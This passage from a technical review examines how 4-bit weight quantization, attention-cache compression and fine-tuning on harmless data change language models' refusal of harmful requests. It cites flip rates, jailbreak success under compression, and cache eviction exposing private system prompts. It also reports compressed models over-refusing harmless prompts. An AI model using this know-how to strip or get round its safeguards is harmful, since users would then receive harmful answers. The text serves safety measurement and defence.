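| **E** added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half of **E** | +2.7 | −5.8 |
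| Twice **E** | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, random errors of the same size did not reproduce the 4-bit shifts, so the shifts don't seem to be these models' general response to any disturbance of that size. Mirroring the 4-bit error reversed the sign of both estimated shifts. Neither mirrored build differed clearly from the original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. The effect also grew almost linearly as Kaya scaled the error up.

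The half-size error in Llama changed the model's likelihoods by only 0.005 nats per token, which a routine check of text quality would probably miss, but compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Splitting the shift into two parts

A short calculation shows why this pattern is what one should expect. A single prompt's label either flips or doesn't, but the compliance rate over many prompts changes fairly smoothly as the weights change. For a modest error, the change in the rate can therefore be approximated by its first two terms. If *a* is the scale of the error,

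shift(*a*) ≈ *a* *L* + *a*² *Q*.

The linear part, *L*, comes from multiplying each weight's error by how sensitive the compliance rate is to that weight, then adding the results. Mirroring changes the sign of every error, so *L* changes sign too. The quadratic part, *Q*, comes from products of two errors, and changing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so *Q* stays the same.

Random errors are as likely to move each weight up as down. Averaged over many draws, their linear effects therefore cancel, but their quadratic effects do not. The remaining effect is the model's *lean*, its general tendency to become more or less compliant when disturbed. Liu and colleagues define a similar quantity for training, the average rise in a model's safety loss under random noise.

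The real error has *a* = 1 and the mirrored one *a* = −1, so their shifts are *L* + *Q* and −*L* + *Q*. Half the difference gives *L*, and half the sum gives *Q*:

- For Llama-3.2-3B, *L* = ½(−10.3 − 3.7) = −7.0 and *Q* = ½(−10.3 + 3.7) = −3.3.
- For Qwen2.5-3B, *L* = ½(6.2 + 3.0) = +4.6 and *Q* = ½(6.2 − 3.0) = +1.6.

Most of the shift in both models is linear. Kaya's 95% intervals for *L* run from −9.1 to −4.9 for Llama and from +2.8 to +6.4 for Qwen. The lean is much less certain. Llama's interval for *Q* runs from −6.6 to 0.0, and Qwen's runs from −1.1 to +4.3, by a rough calculation from Kaya's other intervals. So Llama may have some general tendency to become more cautious, accounting for up to a third of its shift, and Qwen may have no lean.

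The other scales test the formula. At half size, it predicts −4.3 for Llama, where Kaya measured −5.8, and +2.7 for Qwen, which matches the measured value exactly. At double size, it overshoots, predicting about −27 for Llama and +16 for Qwen, where the measured shifts were −17.8 and +10.7. A smaller *Q*, about −0.9 for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen, would fit the doubled errors. Those values are close to the averages of the random draws (−1.1 and +0.4), so the true lean is probably smaller than the mirrored builds alone suggest. The formula may also stop working at double size, where both models had lost far more general quality.

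#### Is the rounding error special?

Kaya classes both shifts as "rounding-specific", meaning that they depend on the particular error. The evidence is thin for a stronger reading of the term, that rounding errors are a special kind of error, because individual random errors also changed Llama's compliance by a lot. One Gaussian draw raised it by 6.5 points, and one shuffled draw lowered it by 7.3.

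The six random shifts in Llama have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real shift is 1.8 standard deviations from their average. If such shifts follow a bell curve, a seventh random error would produce a shift at least that far from the average about 15% of the time. For Qwen the figure is about 5%. Kaya's intervals for these comparisons are narrower because they account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the six random builds.

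The results therefore fit the idea that a 4-bit rounding error is like one draw from many possible errors, each of which consistently pushes the model toward either refusal or compliance. They are evidence against the idea that any error of this size would have pushed the model the same way. With only six draws, it is hard to conclude more. Llama's shuffled errors averaged −4.8 and its Gaussian errors averaged +2.5, so something that shuffling preserves may contribute to Llama's drop, or the difference may be due to chance.

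The controls also depend entirely on an automated judge. The human labels, all from Kaya, cover only the forced-start comparison between the original models and their 4-bit copies. In that comparison, the judge missed many of Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies. Kaya ran none of the controls on harmless prompts, so the split into *L* and *Q* describes only compliance with harmful requests. A negative *L* could come from a lower threshold, better separation or more replies that fail to help.

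### Other 4-bit methods

If each rounding error has its own effect, different ways of rounding the same model should give different shifts. Kaya compared several methods in the same two settings, including the default, which is plain rounding in groups of 64, and MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

| 4-bit method | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
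| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced only Qwen's shift, and MXFP4 reproduced only Llama's. Q4_K_M didn't shift either model significantly, although it changed the labels of 15.8% of Qwen's prompts and 11.5% of Llama's. Its larger bit budget can't fully explain the lack of a significant shift. A version of the default method with groups of 32 used the same 5.00 bits per weight as Kaya's Q4_K_M files and still raised Qwen's compliance by 4.1 points.

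Two quantization methods can push refusal the same way even when their rounding errors are almost unrelated overall. For Llama, the GPTQ error had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the default error, and both lowered compliance. MXFP4's error had a similarity of only 0.07 with the default error, yet it lowered compliance the most. This is possible because the overall similarity is calculated across millions of weights in each matrix, while the linear part of the change in refusal depends only on how the errors line up with the weights' effects on refusal.

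In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused far fewer harmful prompts than the original. In Kaya's study, the AWQ build of the same model hardly changed, and the GPTQ build became less compliant. These conflicting results make it unlikely that either AWQ or GPTQ has a fixed effect on this model's refusals. The studies used different prompts, builds and software, so comparing them does not show which of these factors matters most.

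Even a slight change to the original weights can change the rounding error, which may explain an odd result from Liu and colleagues. After giving Llama-3-8B extra safety training, they applied ten small update steps meant to make it more robust. Each step used the mirrored comparison, measuring the model's loss after adding a random error and after subtracting the same error. The steps did not change attack success under weight noise of scale 2 on any of the three measures. After 4-bit quantization, however, attack success by the HarmBench classifier was 6.7% with the steps and 9.0% without them.

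Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to greater robustness. But the rates imply a test of 300 prompts, so the gain is only seven prompts. The update steps also changed how some weights rounded, so the refined model may just have a more favourable rounding error.

### Why added noise often looks more dangerous

Kaya's random errors averaged close to zero, while Shahani and colleagues saw harmful output rise by as much as 27%. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in how much noise was added, where it was added and what was counted.

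The amount of noise matters because doubling an error doubles its linear effect but quadruples its quadratic effect. A lean that comes from the quadratic part can therefore be too small to notice at the size of 4-bit rounding and still dominate under heavier noise. In the table for Llama-3-8B, attack success according to Llama Guard rose by 2.7, 7.0 and 14.0 points as the weight noise went from 1 to 1.5 to 2. If the rise had grown from 2.7 with the square of the noise, the last two figures would have been 6.0 and 10.7. Activation noise had a steeper effect, with rises of 3.7, 11.0, 29.0 and 54.3 points, compared with 3.7, 9.4, 14.7 and 21.1 for growth with the square of the noise. Such a steep rise looks more like the edge of a safety basin than a gentle curve.

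The location of the noise matters because a rounding error in the weights stays the same for every prompt and token, so its linear effect shifts the results of the whole test. Noise in the activations is usually sampled again each time the model runs, so its linear effects tend to cancel within a single test, leaving mainly a consistent tendency in one direction. An experiment that adds noise to the activations can therefore find a consistent loss of safety even when a fixed weight error of similar size could push the model toward more refusal or more compliance.

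The effect of an error also depends on the layer where it occurs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied shortcuts that make a model faster by computing its activations less exactly. They tested ten models, keeping the weights at full precision. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shortcuts raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.19% to as much as 69.23%, with almost no loss of general usefulness. Errors in the first few layers did the most harm, and errors in the late layers had a negligible effect.

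These approximation errors, however, tended to move the activations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless prompts, so they are not random noise. Because the shift is consistent, much like a linear part, it can do far more damage than an unbiased error of the same size.

The results may depend most on what the experiments counted. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with one of 520 AdvBench prompts before the change, so its compliance could rise but barely fall. Kaya's Llama test started at 45.0% compliance, where noise can move prompts in both directions about equally. A study that reports only harmful output, from models that start with very little of it, will therefore tend to find that noise makes them worse.

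Heavy noise also makes a model's text incoherent, and different judges then score the same replies very differently. When Liu and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to more than 3,200, which means it could no longer write sensible text. The HarmBench classifier classed none of its replies as harmful, Llama Guard labelled 72.3% of them unsafe, and the check for stock refusals counted every one as a successful attack.

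## Why does compressing the attention cache break refusal in some models and not others?

Compressing the attention cache puts errors into the model's stored record of the current conversation, including the user's request. When the cache was compressed to 4 bits, one model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests, while another with 9 billion refused almost as many as before.

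### Storing less precisely and storing less

The cache holds a key vector **k** and a value vector **v** for each earlier token at every layer. To produce the next token, each layer computes a query vector **q**, compares it with every stored key, and takes a weighted average of the values. The weight on each token is proportional to exp(**q** · **k** / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. An error in a key therefore changes how much weight its token gets, while an error in a value changes the information that token adds to the average.

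Serving software can shrink the cache in several ways. Quantization keeps every token's entry but stores its numbers with fewer bits. Eviction deletes the entries of some tokens, often those that have received little attention, and leaves the rest unchanged. Merging combines the values of discarded tokens with those of the tokens that remain.

Eviction can remove most of an instruction while leaving the text around it intact. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that common eviction methods delete more of some instructions than of others. The model then stops following the instructions that lost the most, and can reveal a system prompt that it should keep private. A deployer's safety instructions could be lost the same way. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that aggressive eviction can weaken the effect of safety training, and proposes adjusting the scores that determine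 which tokens stay in the cache.

### Eleven models with different breaking points

In the largest study of cache quantization, Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits and lowered only the cache's precision. Their 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest, a set of instruction-following tasks and a small set of their own. They used WildGuard to label each reply as refusal or compliance.

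The main measure is the *conditional flip rate*, the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance after compression. The table gives this rate on AdvBench for six of the models. The figure in brackets is the compressed model's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the original model's.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% (6,900×) | 80.6% (10,700×) | 80.2% (8,100×) |
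| Mistral-7B | 15.2% (1.03×) | 17.1% (1.35×) | 80.2% (27×) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% (1.03×) | 20.1% (1.26×) | 83.1% (42×) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% (1.09×) | 51.6% (9.1×) | 85.5% (14,000×) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% (1.12×) | 1.7% (4.8×) | 58.1% (254×) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% (1.02×) | 0.8% (1.5×) | 91.8% (335×) |

Refusal began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B, so no low precision was safe for every model. Within a family, larger models seem to tolerate more compression. Qwen-2.5-72B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 98.4% of them at 2 bits.

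At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803, and the share of instruction-following tasks it passed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Xu and colleagues call this kind of collapse "silent" because perplexity can miss it, but any routine quality check would have caught this one. The other large collapses in the table also came with badly damaged text prediction.

The 8-bit floating-point cache formats in vLLM, a widely used serving program, are more worrying for deployers. These formats use some bits for an exponent, which leaves only two or three for the number's digits. With the coarser format, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals of 100 AdvBench prompts fell from 99 to 69, and with the finer one they fell to 93. Evenly spaced 8-bit values reduced the same model's refusals by only 0.2%, so deployers can infer little about the risk from knowing only that a cache is 8-bit.

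#### Mistral-7B's missing refusals

Mistral-7B, the main example of silent failure, lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits with almost no change in perplexity. But its overall refusal rate on AdvBench barely changed, from 63.1% to 61.9%. The model originally refused 328 of the 520 prompts. After compression, it answered 50 of those but refused 44 that it had previously answered. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time. At 3 bits, 56 refusals disappeared and 58 new ones appeared.

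This is churn with no detectable shift. Mistral-7B answers over a third of AdvBench's harmful prompts to begin with, so many prompts probably have margins near zero. Adding a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests cut the flip rate at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, which is consistent with the instruction moving those margins well above zero. The 50 lost refusals still gave users harmful answers, but they are poor evidence that 4-bit caching made Mistral-7B less safe overall.

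### One scale for every channel

Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to how quantization shares its scale. Each position in a key or value vector is a *channel*, and its range is the spread of its values across tokens. In most models, a few *outlier channels* have far wider ranges than the others. When a whole layer shares one scale, the widest channel sets the distance between the allowed values:

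step = widest range / (2^*b* − 1), where *b* is the number of bits.

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 100 and another has a range of 5. At 4 bits, a shared scale has 15 steps of 100/15 ≈ 6.7 each. The narrow channel's range is smaller than one step, so its values all round to the same number or to two neighbouring ones, and most of its information is lost. With its own scale, the narrow channel would have steps of 5/15 ≈ 0.33 and keep most of its detail.

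If refusal depends on narrow channels, a shared scale could destroy refusal while leaving enough information in the wide channels for ordinary text. The keys seem to matter most. According to the paper, quantizing only the keys to 4 bits caused at least 76% as many flips as quantizing both keys and values in eight of the nine models compared. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the flip rate was 92.2% with only the keys quantized and 0.6% with only the values quantized.

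#### Per-Channel Reduction

To find out whether the shared scale is responsible, Xu and colleagues first quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits and find the layer that causes the most flips, which they call the critical layer. They then quantize that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel. *Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR) is the share of the damage that separate scales prevent:

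PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale).

The critical layer in Qwen-2.5-7B is the first one. With a shared scale, 33 of 48 refusals flipped, and with separate scales 15 did, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or about 54.5%. Gemma-2-9B has a PCR of 100%, but that figure is based on only the three refusals that its critical layer flipped with a shared scale.

A formula links PCR to the channels' ranges. Rounding to evenly spaced values gives an average squared error of about step²/12. With a shared scale, every channel's error is proportional to the square of the widest range, *R*. With separate scales, each channel's error is proportional to the square of its own range, *R*ᵢ. For the channels that refusal depends on, the share of squared error that separate scales remove is therefore

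1 − (mean of *R*ᵢ²) / *R*².

If those channels have a range of 5 and the widest has 100, the result is 1 − 25/10,000 = 99.75%. If their ranges are 90 and 100, it is 1 − 9,050/10,000 = 9.5%. The formula describes rounding error, but the measured PCR is based on refusals, so the two should agree only if more error reliably means more flips. The step²/12 rule also assumes that many steps fit across each channel's range, but few fit across the narrow channels the theory is meant to explain.

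#### Three types of failure

PCR and the number of vulnerable layers together give three proposed types.

- **Outlier-crushes-safety.** Refusal depends on narrow channels, and an outlier's wide range destroys their detail. PCR is high, and finer scales should restore refusal.
- **Outlier-as-safety.** Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. PCR is low, so finer scales should not help, and the remedy is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits.
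- **Multi-layer dilution.** Refusal depends on many layers, so damage accumulates even if no single layer is decisive. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of 48 layers each caused more than 10% of refusals to flip when quantized alone.

Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case of the first type. At 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut the model's flip rate from 92.0% to 2.7%. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, the same change only cut the flip rate from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced it to 1.9% and used 7% more memory, which is good evidence that the damage begins in those layers.

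The second type is mostly hypothetical. Xu and colleagues assign it to models with a PCR below 30%, but the lowest PCR among their eleven models was 50.0%. It is also unclear from the theory why refusal would fail at all in such a model, because a wide channel keeps most of its resolution under a shared scale.

PCR estimates for Qwen-2.5-7B also vary too much to give a stable diagnosis. They range from 51.5% to 74.2% across the paper's prompt sets, and the paper's decision rule changes at 70%. Above that cut-off, with few vulnerable layers, the rule is to use finer scales alone, which barely helped Qwen. DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5%, yet KIVI, a quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, still left 66.4% of its refusals flipped at 2 bits. KIVI never increased the flip rate in the eight models tested, so sharing scales seems to cause part of the damage, but PCR is much less reliable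 as a guide to how much a fix will help.

#### Why the collapse is so sudden

Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals when its cache was compressed to 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues explain such jumps by prompts' margins, meaning how far each prompt is from the boundary between refusal and compliance. If rounding adds unbiased noise with standard deviation *σ* to a margin *m*, a refused prompt flips with probability Φ(−*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For a margin of 1, the probability is 2% when *σ* is 0.5 and 31% when *σ* is 2. If most prompts have similar margins, they become vulnerable at about the same precision.

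This can explain why the flip rate rises suddenly, but not why it rises so high. A refused prompt has a positive margin, so the formula never gives a flip probability above 50%, however large the noise. Gemma and Qwen both exceeded 90%. Either the rounding errors push consistently toward compliance, or the models no longer respond meaningfully to the request.

An experiment on the refusal direction does not settle why compression breaks refusal in only some models. At the critical layer, the rounding error along that direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. But Qwen's error was about 4.5 times as large overall, which accounts for more than half of that gap on a multiplicative scale. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it does not show whether the error pushed the models toward refusing or complying.

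It is also unsettled why refusal is more concentrated in some models and more distributed in others. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, and not to architecture. But the eleven models come from several developers and differ in both post-training and architecture, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

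### Both failures at 3 bits

The conditional flip rate counts only refusals that turn into compliance, so it misses over-refusal and any harmful requests that the compressed model newly refuses. The full results include both refusal rates, which move in several directions at 3 bits. The table orders the models by how much compression damaged their text prediction. The outcome labels are tentative because the two prompt sets are not matched.

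| Model | Perplexity | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, safe XSTest | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.2× | 63.4% → 78.1% | 12.0% → 22.4% | More cautious |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3× | 44.1% → 33.4% | 2.0% → 2.0% | Less guarded or worse separation |
| Mistral-7B | 1.3× | 35.6% → 32.2% | 7.2% → 9.2% | Little change |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5× | 72.8% → 71.6% | 16.4% → 20.0% | Little change |
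| Yi-1.5-34B | 2.4× | 50.6% → 57.8% | 4.4% → 14.8% | More cautious |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.6× | 37.5% → 35.9% | 4.0% → 4.8% | Little change |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.6× | 66.9% → 61.2% | 3.2% → 7.2% | Slightly worse separation |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8× | 65.3% → 76.6% | 7.6% → 30.4% | More cautious or worse separation |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.9× | 63.1% → 35.3% | 7.2% → 52.4% | Worse separation |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9.1× | 51.9% → 32.8% | 17.2% → 58.0% | Worse separation |
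| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10,700× | 62.5% → 35.3% | 4.8% → 92.8% | Text broken |

Mistral-Small-24B and Yi-1.5-9B are the most informative pair, because both could still predict ordinary text fairly well after compression. Mistral-Small-24B refused 52 harmful HarmBench requests that it had answered before compression, and answered 5 that it had refused. Yi-1.5-9B refused 20 that it had answered before, and answered 54 that it had refused. The same kind of compression made Mistral-Small-24B refuse more and Yi-1.5-9B comply more, and neither split is plausibly due to chance.

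Mistral-Small-24B's over-refusal nearly doubled after compression, although its conditional flip rate on HarmBench was only 2.5%. The published XSTest figures, which include unsafe contrasts, give a rough estimate of how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This separation, *d′*, was 2.5 before compression and between 2.0 and 2.8 after, so a lower threshold for refusing could explain the whole change.

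Phi-3.5-mini and DeepSeek-7B are the strongest candidates for a real loss of separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On XSTest, the *d′* of both models fell from above 2.4 to near zero, so they refused the two kinds of prompt about equally often. Their perplexity also rose at least fivefold, so some of the outputs counted as refusals may have been unusable text.

### The two-sided collapse at 2 bits

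With its attention cache compressed to 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of safe XSTest prompts and stopped refusing 54.9% of the unsafe ones it had refused before compression. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of separation between safe and unsafe prompts.

Compression also seems to have made Yi worse at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones. Yi originally refused 153 of the 200 unsafe prompts (76.5%). Compression flipped 84 of those refusals, leaving 69. The paper does not report how many of the other 47 unsafe prompts the compressed model newly refused, so its refusal rate on unsafe prompts is between 34.5% and 58.0%, well below its 85.2% on safe ones. The separation, *d′*, fell from 2.8 to between −1.4 and −0.8.

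If a model lost all separation between safe and unsafe prompts, *d′* would fall only to zero. A negative value means that the model refuses safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, and the same bound gives a negative *d′* for all eleven models at 2 bits. Compression seems unlikely to make every model favour harmful requests. A more likely explanation is that the models were producing gibberish, which the judge, WildGuard, labelled differently depending on the prompt. Perplexity had risen 42-fold for Yi and at least 9-fold for every other model. WildGuard reads the prompt along with the reply, so it could count nonsense after a harmless question as refusal and nonsense after a harmful one as compliance.

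Another experiment in the paper confirms that incoherent text sometimes counted as refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, quantizing only the keys flipped 18 refusals, while quantizing both keys and values flipped only 8, so the model appeared safer with more of its cache quantized. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts that flipped only when the keys alone were quantized. Those replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, but when the values were quantized too, the replies averaged 76 characters and were much less coherent, and WildGuard labelled them as refusals.

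Human checking could not have exposed this problem. Two annotators labelled 200 replies, and WildGuard agreed with their final labels on 94%. But the annotators were told to label garbled replies as refusals, and the flip rates they rechecked all come from AdvBench, which has no safe prompts. The 85.2% figure probably overstates how often Yi actually declined a harmless request, since many users would have received an unusable reply instead.

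### Compression can also disrupt jailbreaks

Attacks on compressed models have similarly mixed results. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared eviction, merging and quantization by testing four models of about 7 billion parameters each against four kinds of jailbreak. Each attack used 50 harmful AdvBench requests. The researchers counted a success only when a language-model judge gave the reply its top score, because keyword matching produced many false positives.

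Compression often made attacks fail, especially those that surround or disguise the harmful request with other text. One such attack on Llama-2 succeeded 54% of the time with the full cache and 16% with the smallest evicted cache. Ma and colleagues argue that these attacks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. Eviction keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, so it deletes the request and keeps the distracting text. If so, the attack fails because the request is gone, not necessarily because the model recognises harm better. They add that some attacks were optimised against the full cache and may fail just because the compressed model behaves differently.

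Merging had the opposite effect on an attack that places examples of harmful answers before the request. The attack never worked on Llama-2 with the full cache, but it worked up to 34% of the time with merging, and merging in just the first two layers was enough to reach that rate. Ma and colleagues found that the activations for harmful prompts had moved away from the refusal direction and overlapped with those for harmless ones. On Mistral, the attack already worked 80% of the time with the full cache, and merging raised that only to 84%.

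Merging also badly damaged Llama-2's general ability, cutting its score on one test of document question answering from 20.2 to 0.9. A modified method that limits repeated merging raised the score to 18.9 and cut the attack's success to zero, so it may have worked more by restoring the model's general ability than by restoring its refusals specifically.

Compressing the cache of Qwen-2.5-7B can appear to make it safer or less safe, depending on the measure. With a 4-bit cache, Ma and colleagues saw one attack's success rate fall from 78% to zero, while Xu and colleagues found that the model lost 90.3% of its refusals. The two studies used different quantizers and prompts, but unusable replies could produce both results, since a garbled reply neither refuses a request nor gives the full harmful answer that the stricter judge requires. Ma and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless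 requests, so their results cannot show whether over-refusal rose as attack success fell.

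## Which way does fine-tuning move refusal, and why?

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more or less, depending mostly on whether the training examples include refusals. A chat model trained further on ordinary questions with helpful answers usually complies with harmful requests more often. A model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals usually also refuses harmless requests more often, especially those that resemble the harmful ones.

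### Harmless data usually weakens refusal

Most of the experiments use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix **W** and trains two thin matrices, **B** and **A**; the model then uses **W** + **BA** in place of **W**. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

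Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming tasks, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, using 1,600 examples per run and a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

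The table gives each model's rate of compliance with 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, as a range over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 34–58% | 36–43% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25–26% | 25–32% | 23–34% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 46–52% | 77–92% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
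| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 10–18% | 14–15% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 19–29% | 29–48% | 7–12% | 24–36% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 16–24% | 11–19% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 16–22% | 14–17% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |

Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if it raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points. All 21 Alpaca runs met this standard, as did 18 of the 21 Dolly runs and 15 of the 21 Code-Alpaca runs. The median rise was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 points for Code-Alpaca. In the nine runs that fell short, compliance still rose by 2 to 10 points.

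Fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA mostly had little effect on refusal. The one exception is OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the same model on MedQA left its refusals intact, and nobody has explained the difference.

The random seed can greatly change the result of a single comparison. The three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca used the same recipe but ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%, a spread of 26 points. A researcher who ran only one of them could report either a mild effect or a severe one. The median spread was smaller, at 5 points.

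Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the three instruction datasets, the models complied with 41 to 84% of the harmful requests. Llama's compliance rate ranged from 53.5% to 84.4% across its three runs on Dolly.

#### What happens with longer training

Each of these runs used only 1,600 examples, a small part of a dataset such as Alpaca, and longer training has produced different results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for five passes through each of five datasets. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start,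 and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful replies, was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, reports no such recovery. Over five passes through Alpaca or Dolly, compliance with harmful requests in a Llama and a Mistral model kept rising or stayed elevated.

Some of the swings that Vishnubhotla and colleagues recorded reflect how judges labelled the replies rather than changes in refusal. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began to answer everything that way, so a harmful request might get a single letter in reply. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Judges also disagreed about fluent replies, and the measured effect of training on Alpaca depended on whether the judge looked for compliance or for harmful content.

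### The model can still register the harm

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals by making a model forget how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations. They trained probes on each original model to separate the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned copies. These included the 105 runs in the table, the fully trained models and 15 copies of an eighth model.

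They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the formatting between the request and the reply. The model computes the first word of its reply at this second token.

At the end of the request, the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 copies, and the distance between the two groups was 97 to 113% of the original. This was true even of a Ministral-8B copy that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the reply, copies with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original distance, compared with 87% for copies that still refused.

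On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, harmless requests stayed near 0 after fine-tuning, while harmful ones moved toward 0. Just before the reply, the bank-robbery request described at the start of this topic scored 1.02 in the original Llama model, 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and 1.01 after training on GSM8K. Across the copies with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that a model went on to answer had a median score of 0.39 just before the reply, but 0.95 at the end of the request.

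So these models seem to detect the harm but fail to turn it into a refusal. The requests that got through were not mainly borderline cases, and the original model's probe score barely predicted which harmful requests a fine-tuned copy would answer. Fine-tuning therefore looks different from small random errors, which mostly flip decisions on prompts whose margins are already near zero.

The internal change also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the distance just before the reply had dropped to 50% of its original value after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 45%. Harmful compliance had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

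A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and copies with weakened refusal kept 84% of the distance at the end of the request, compared with 46% just before the reply. The two places still differ, but it is probably too strong to say that nothing was forgotten.

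#### The answers matter more than the questions

The probes do not show which feature of the data causes the change. Fraser and colleagues narrowed it down by training Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca twice, once with the datasets' own answers and once with answers the model had written. They then tested the resulting models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

Training the model on its own answers did far less damage. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it began. Both versions used the same questions and training procedure, so most of the damage must come from the unfamiliar answers.

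This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning changes how the model opens its replies when the training answers are in someone else's style, but changes little when the model would have given those answers anyway. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the effect on refusal, though, because the answers in GSM8K aren't the model's own either, and training on them usually doesn't change refusal. Perhaps a narrow format for mathematics problems carries over less to other requests than a general style of answering does.

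The result comes from one very small model, and it is unclear how much safety training that model had, because the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. The model's compliance also varied with the seed, ranging from 73% to 82% of harmful requests after four passes through Dolly.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, and it then complied with harmful requests less often. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after customers' training. If so, experiments on open-weight models may overstate the risk for customers of such services.

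#### Teaching refusal earlier

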